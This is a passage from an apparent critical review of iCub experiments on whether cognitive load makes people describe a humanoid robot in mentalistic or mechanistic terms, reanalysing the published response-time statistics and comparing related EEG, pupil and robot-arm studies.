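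These scenarios differ from watching iCub reach for a ball. They state what the person knew and wanted, so readers only have to decide whether a known side effect counts as intentional, rather than infer a mental state from behavior. People's views about blame and praise may affect that decision, but would not affect a choice between "understood" and "tracked" in the same way.

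## Where the two views part, and what the response times show

Most of the cognitive load studies of human action measured what people answered or how accurately they answered, while the iCub experiments measured how quickly people chose between two acceptable answers. The two sets of results may therefore both be right, even though they seem to conflict. The dispute is over what we can infer from a faster choice about how people understand a robot.

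### Faster choices or different beliefs?

Spatola and colleagues framed their hypothesis in terms of response speed, and load barely changed what people chose. Complex grids raised the share of mentalistic choices by about one percentage point in Experiment 2, two in Experiment 3 and five in Experiment 4. Only the last rise was significant, with a 95% confidence interval of one to nine points.

Yet their conclusion is about how often people represent a robot in physical terms, as well as how fast. They write that this representation is "less likely to be activated when cognitive resources are scarce", and the five points in Experiment 4 are almost the only direct support for that claim.

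Response times from an earlier study also raise a problem for the claim that the mentalistic reading comes first and fastest. If it does, people should choose mentalistic descriptions faster even under little cognitive load. *Human vs Humanoid* (Marchesi, Spatola and colleagues, 2021) had tested this without adding any load. Participants judged whether mentalistic and mechanistic descriptions fitted the behavior of a human or a humanoid robot. For the human, they accepted mentalistic descriptions more often and responded to them faster. For the robot, they preferred mechanistic descriptions but did not respond faster to either kind. The researchers concluded from the response times that both stances fit a robot about equally well.

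The human result calls for some caution, because mechanistic sentences about people sound odd, and odd sentences may take longer to judge. The robot result is harder to dismiss. Marchesi, Spatola and Wykowska worked on both papers, but the 2022 paper cites the earlier one only to show that the scenarios suit response-time experiments, and does not discuss the lack of a speed difference.

The low-load trials of 2022 agree with the earlier study. With simple grids, the mentalistic advantage was 69 milliseconds in Experiment 2 and 43 in Experiment 4. The average of the two, weighted by precision, is about 56 milliseconds (95% confidence interval −45 to 158). There may be a small advantage, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish it from none.

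Spatola and colleagues report that people in Experiment 2 were 222 milliseconds faster with mentalistic descriptions overall. This figure can't be an average across the two kinds of grid, because it is larger than the advantage with either. Most likely, the statistical software treated complex grids as the baseline, which would make the "overall" figure an estimate for high load. The same explanation fits the 337 milliseconds they report for Experiment 4.

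Someone who holds that the mentalistic reading is the default can reply that people with spare cognitive resources bypass it so efficiently that the two readings take about the same time. This is consistent with the theory but makes it harder to test, because equal speeds then count neither for nor against it. Experiment 1 also remains the only one of the four to show a mentalistic advantage without a heavy load.

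### How much can Experiment 1 carry?

Experiment 1 included the nine scenarios that the researchers later dropped because the two sentences for each one differed too much in length. The researchers did not report whether the result holds without them.

Sentence length probably matters less here than it would have in the later experiments. Participants had at least five seconds with each description before they had to decide, so most should have finished reading. In the main comparison, people who kept the mentalistic description when it came first and people who changed had also read the same kinds of sentences in the same order. Length could affect this comparison only if people tended to change on the scenarios whose sentences differed in length.

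The larger difference, 374 milliseconds, could more easily be due to the wording of the sentences. It compares changing to a mechanistic description with changing to a mentalistic one, so people had just read a different kind of sentence in each case. If the mechanistic sentences were longer or clumsier, people might have hesitated over them for that reason alone. Rerunning the analysis on the 25 better-matched scenarios would be an easy way to check this.

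Even with better sentences, participants would still have interpreted the scene with someone else's explanation in front of them, because they saw the first description together with the photographs. Their slowness to abandon a mentalistic description shows that they tend to stick with it once they have read it, but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

### Did load speed up one choice or slow down the other?

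The gap would also widen if load slowed both kinds of choice, but mechanistic ones more. Mentalizing would then still take effort, though less than mechanistic reasoning, and a proponent of the effort view could accept that. Faster mentalistic choices under load would be much stronger evidence against the effort view.

The combined score of speed and choice is the only published evidence on this point. In Experiment 2, the score for mentalistic choices fell under high load (95% confidence interval for the fall: 21 to 434 milliseconds). Since load left the proportion of choices almost unchanged, the fall mostly reflects faster responses. In Experiment 4, the score did not change significantly.

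The evidence for faster mentalizing comes from one experiment. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska did not report the matching test for mechanistic choices, which would have shown whether those choices slowed down.

Hurrying might explain why people sped up in Experiment 2, but it doesn't fit all the results. They had to remember the grid until after they had chosen, so anyone struggling with a complex pattern had a reason to choose quickly. In Experiment 4 the grid test came before the choice, which removed that reason, and the combined score showed no speeding up. But hurrying should also have affected Experiment 3, where the grid test again came after the choice, and it didn't. Hurrying also doesn't explain why mentalistic choices would speed up more than mechanistic ones.

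Another complication is that although the experimenters decided which grid people saw, participants decided which scenarios got a mentalistic answer, and they presumably gave it where it seemed to fit. Their speed partly reflects how sure they were. In *I Am Looking for Your Mind* (2021), a pupil dilation study from the same laboratory, people responded faster when they moved the slider to either extreme than when they left it near the middle. If load changed which scenarios people felt sure about, the gap could widen without any change in the effort of mentalizing. The statistical models account for some scenarios being slower than others, but not for load changing which ones people feel sure about.

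### Early or late?

The claim that load acts early rests on a significant result in Experiment 4 and a null result in Experiment 3. That does not show that load had different effects in the two experiments, because the same effect can narrowly reach significance in one sample and miss it in another. Spatola and colleagues did not test the difference directly, but their published figures allow a rough test.

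The interaction between load and choice was 276 milliseconds in Experiment 4 and −147 in Experiment 3. Dividing the width of each 95% confidence interval by 3.92 gives standard errors, a measure of uncertainty, of about 96 and 113. Then:

*difference = 276 − (−147) = 423 milliseconds*

*standard error of the difference = √(96² + 113²) ≈ 148 milliseconds*

*z = 423 ÷ 148 ≈ 2.9*

A z-value beyond about 2 is conventionally significant, and 2.9 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004. The same calculation for Experiments 2 and 3 gives a z of about 2.3. On this evidence, the timing of the load did matter, and the authors had a stronger case than the one they presented.

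The calculation assumes that different people took part in each experiment and that a positive number means the same thing in both. The second assumption is probably safe, since the authors describe the same analysis each time, but they give no breakdown for Experiment 3 to confirm it. If the sign were reversed in Experiment 3, the difference would shrink to about 129 milliseconds and z to 0.9, which is no evidence of a difference.

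The same method shows no reliable difference between Experiments 2 and 4 (z ≈ 0.7), so we can't tell from the response times whether load has a bigger effect when it continues during the choice.

A more serious worry concerns the grids themselves. The paper reports memory accuracy only for the pretest, but the main results allow a rough estimate. Each statistical test has a number called its degrees of freedom, which in models like these roughly tracks how many trials were analyzed. When the researchers kept only trials with correct grid answers, this number fell from about 1,502 to 1,023 in Experiment 2, which suggests that people passed roughly two-thirds of the grid tests. In Experiment 4 it fell from about 1,486 to 680, which suggests that they passed less than half. Guessing would produce about 50% correct, because half of the test grids matched the original.

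This inference is indirect. The keys for "yes" and "no" swapped places on half the trials, so people may have remembered the grid but pressed the wrong key. But if participants in Experiment 4 were close to guessing, the effect of the complex grids is unclear. Some participants may have given up on the hard grids and had *more* attention to spare for the robot. The check on correct trials would not help, since many of those answers would have been lucky guesses. The raw data, which Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska said they would post when the paper was accepted, should settle the matter.

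Even if the grids worked, they may not have affected perception. In Experiment 4, people took the grid test between seeing the scenario and reading the descriptions. If the complex test took longer or was more distracting, they could have forgotten more details of the robot's movements. They might then have chosen a mentalistic description because they remembered the robot's goal better than its movements, even if they had first seen the scene in both ways.

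Brain recordings can get closer to the first moments of perception. In *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025) taught 30 people positive, neutral or negative short stories about 18 robots, then recorded their brain activity while they viewed the robots' faces. In one negative story, a robot reported children to the secret police. Negative stories changed the brain's response as early as 129 to 179 milliseconds after a face appeared, at a stage associated with face perception. They also changed a later response, at about 400 to 600 milliseconds, associated with more deliberate evaluation. Between these two stages, there was no sign of the fast emotional reaction that similar stories produce for human faces.

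Maier and colleagues conclude that people rapidly attribute mental states to robots as part of seeing them. When asked directly, the same people leaned slightly towards mechanistic explanations, averaging −7 on a scale from −50 to 50. The default theory would predict this pattern of a quick social response followed by a mechanistic judgement.

But the study did not manipulate load, so it did not directly test whether the quick response takes little mental effort. Positive stories had no detectable effect on the brain response, and the early change might mean only that the brain processed the robot as more like a face. "Early" also means something different in this study than in the iCub experiments, where the early stage is the five seconds people spent looking at photographs, which is long enough to form a first impression and reconsider it several times.

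### Does everyone start from the same place?

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska acknowledge several limits. They used one robot, and a less humanlike one might not prompt a social reading at all. They had no human comparison, so they can't say whether the effect of load is specific to how people understand robots. They also expect mentalizing to decline as people get used to a robot, as other kinds of anthropomorphism do. If so, the default may arise partly because the robot is new to people.

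They also note that their confidence intervals are wide, and attribute this to strong differences between people. Wide intervals can also come from noisy responses or small samples. If they are right, though, the analyses may not account for all of those differences. The models appear to allow for some people being slower than others, but to assume that load affects everyone's choices in the same way. The degrees of freedom suggest this because they are close to the number of trials. They would normally be much closer to the number of people if the models let the effect of load vary from person to person. If that effect does vary, the true intervals are wider than the published ones. The interactions in Experiments 1 and 2 had p-values of 0.034 and 0.031, so even slightly wider intervals could make them non-significant.

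The pupil study gives some reason to expect such variation. Pupils widen with mental effort, so if everyone starts with the mentalistic reading, pupils should widen more when people settle on a mechanistic one. In *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, participants watched a real iCub play a card game on a laptop. In one session it replayed a human's head and eye movements, and in the other it repeated a single pattern. After each session, participants answered half of the scenario questionnaire while a camera recorded one pupil.

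The main analysis covered 21 people whose answers leaned clearly mechanistic or mentalistic. The nine who leaned mechanistic had larger pupils when their answer matched the behavior they had just watched, that is, mentalistic after the humanlike session and mechanistic after the repetitive one (p = 0.005). The 12 who leaned mentalistic tended to have larger pupils for mentalistic answers, whatever they had watched, though this was not significant (p = 0.083). Neither group showed the simple pattern of larger pupils, a sign of extra effort, for mechanistic answers.

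These groups are tiny, and the researchers formed them from the same questionnaire answers that they then tried to predict. Larger pupils can also reflect arousal rather than effort. In their interpretation, the researchers distinguish people who are prone to the intentional stance from those who "by default, adopt the design stance". In the following year's load paper, however, two of them treated the social reading as the default for people in general. *Human vs Humanoid* also points to individual differences, since people with a strong tendency to anthropomorphize accepted mentalistic descriptions faster.

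A study by another group complicates things further. In *Effects of Cognitive Load Variation on Anthropomorphism*, Rais, Kühnlenz and Kühnlenz (2024) had 32 people pass a Lego brick back and forth with a physical robot arm, once while remembering an eight-digit number and once with nothing to remember. Afterwards participants rated the robot and how demanding the task had felt. When they had a number to remember, those who found the task more demanding also rated the robot as more sociable (p = 0.002) and more animate (p = 0.040). The researchers found no significant association when participants had nothing to remember.

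This is weaker support for the default than it sounds. Rais and colleagues did not report whether people rated the robot higher with the number than without it, the comparison that would show an effect of load. A correlation with felt effort might only mean that some people give high ratings to everything. Felt effort was also not associated with ratings on the agency scale, which covers beliefs, thoughts and intentions and is the closest of the four scales to mentalizing. The researchers suggest that this scale may not suit a robot arm.

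The same team has since qualified its result. In *Towards the Impact of Negative Attitudes towards Robots*, Rais, Kühnlenz and Kühnlenz (2026) used the same brick task and found that the association between load and anthropomorphism differed significantly depending on how negative participants' attitudes towards robots were, which they write puts earlier findings into perspective. An average effect of load could therefore depend on who takes part. The iCub samples were mostly people in their early twenties recruited through social media.

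Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the four iCub experiments. The closest work is Spatola and Chaminade's research on anthropomorphism.

### Do the two descriptions represent two ways of thinking?

All four experiments treat a mentalistic choice as the product of a social system and a mechanistic choice as the product of a physical one. Datteri argues that someone can think about a machine in mental and mechanical terms at once, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. He also objects that the questionnaire leaves out rationality.

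Datteri gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. An observer might think that the robot wants to recharge and believes the docking station is in the kitchen. The observer might also think that, like any machine, it follows a fixed rule that makes it turn towards the kitchen whenever it has that desire and that belief. Such an observer attributes mental states to the robot without assuming that it is rational, and still sees it as a mechanism. Datteri calls this a kind of "mentalistic design stance" and suspects that ordinary people often take it, although he notes that nobody has tested this yet.

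Someone who thinks this way about iCub doesn't have to switch between the two descriptions. She could accept both and pick whichever seemed more informative. Under load, she might then choose the mentalistic sentence more often simply because it is the better summary. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* found that the questionnaire has a reliable structure, meaning that people's answers follow a consistent pattern, but this doesn't show whether those answers come from two competing systems.

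Prediction, the missing half of the intentional stance, may be easier to test. Datteri points to a 1995 experiment by Gergely and colleagues, in which 12-month-old infants watched a ball take a curved path around an obstacle. When the obstacle was removed, the infants were more surprised if the ball took the same curved path than if it went straight, as if they expected it to take the sensible route. A similar experiment with robots could measure what people expect a robot to do next, under high and low load, without asking them to choose between sentences.
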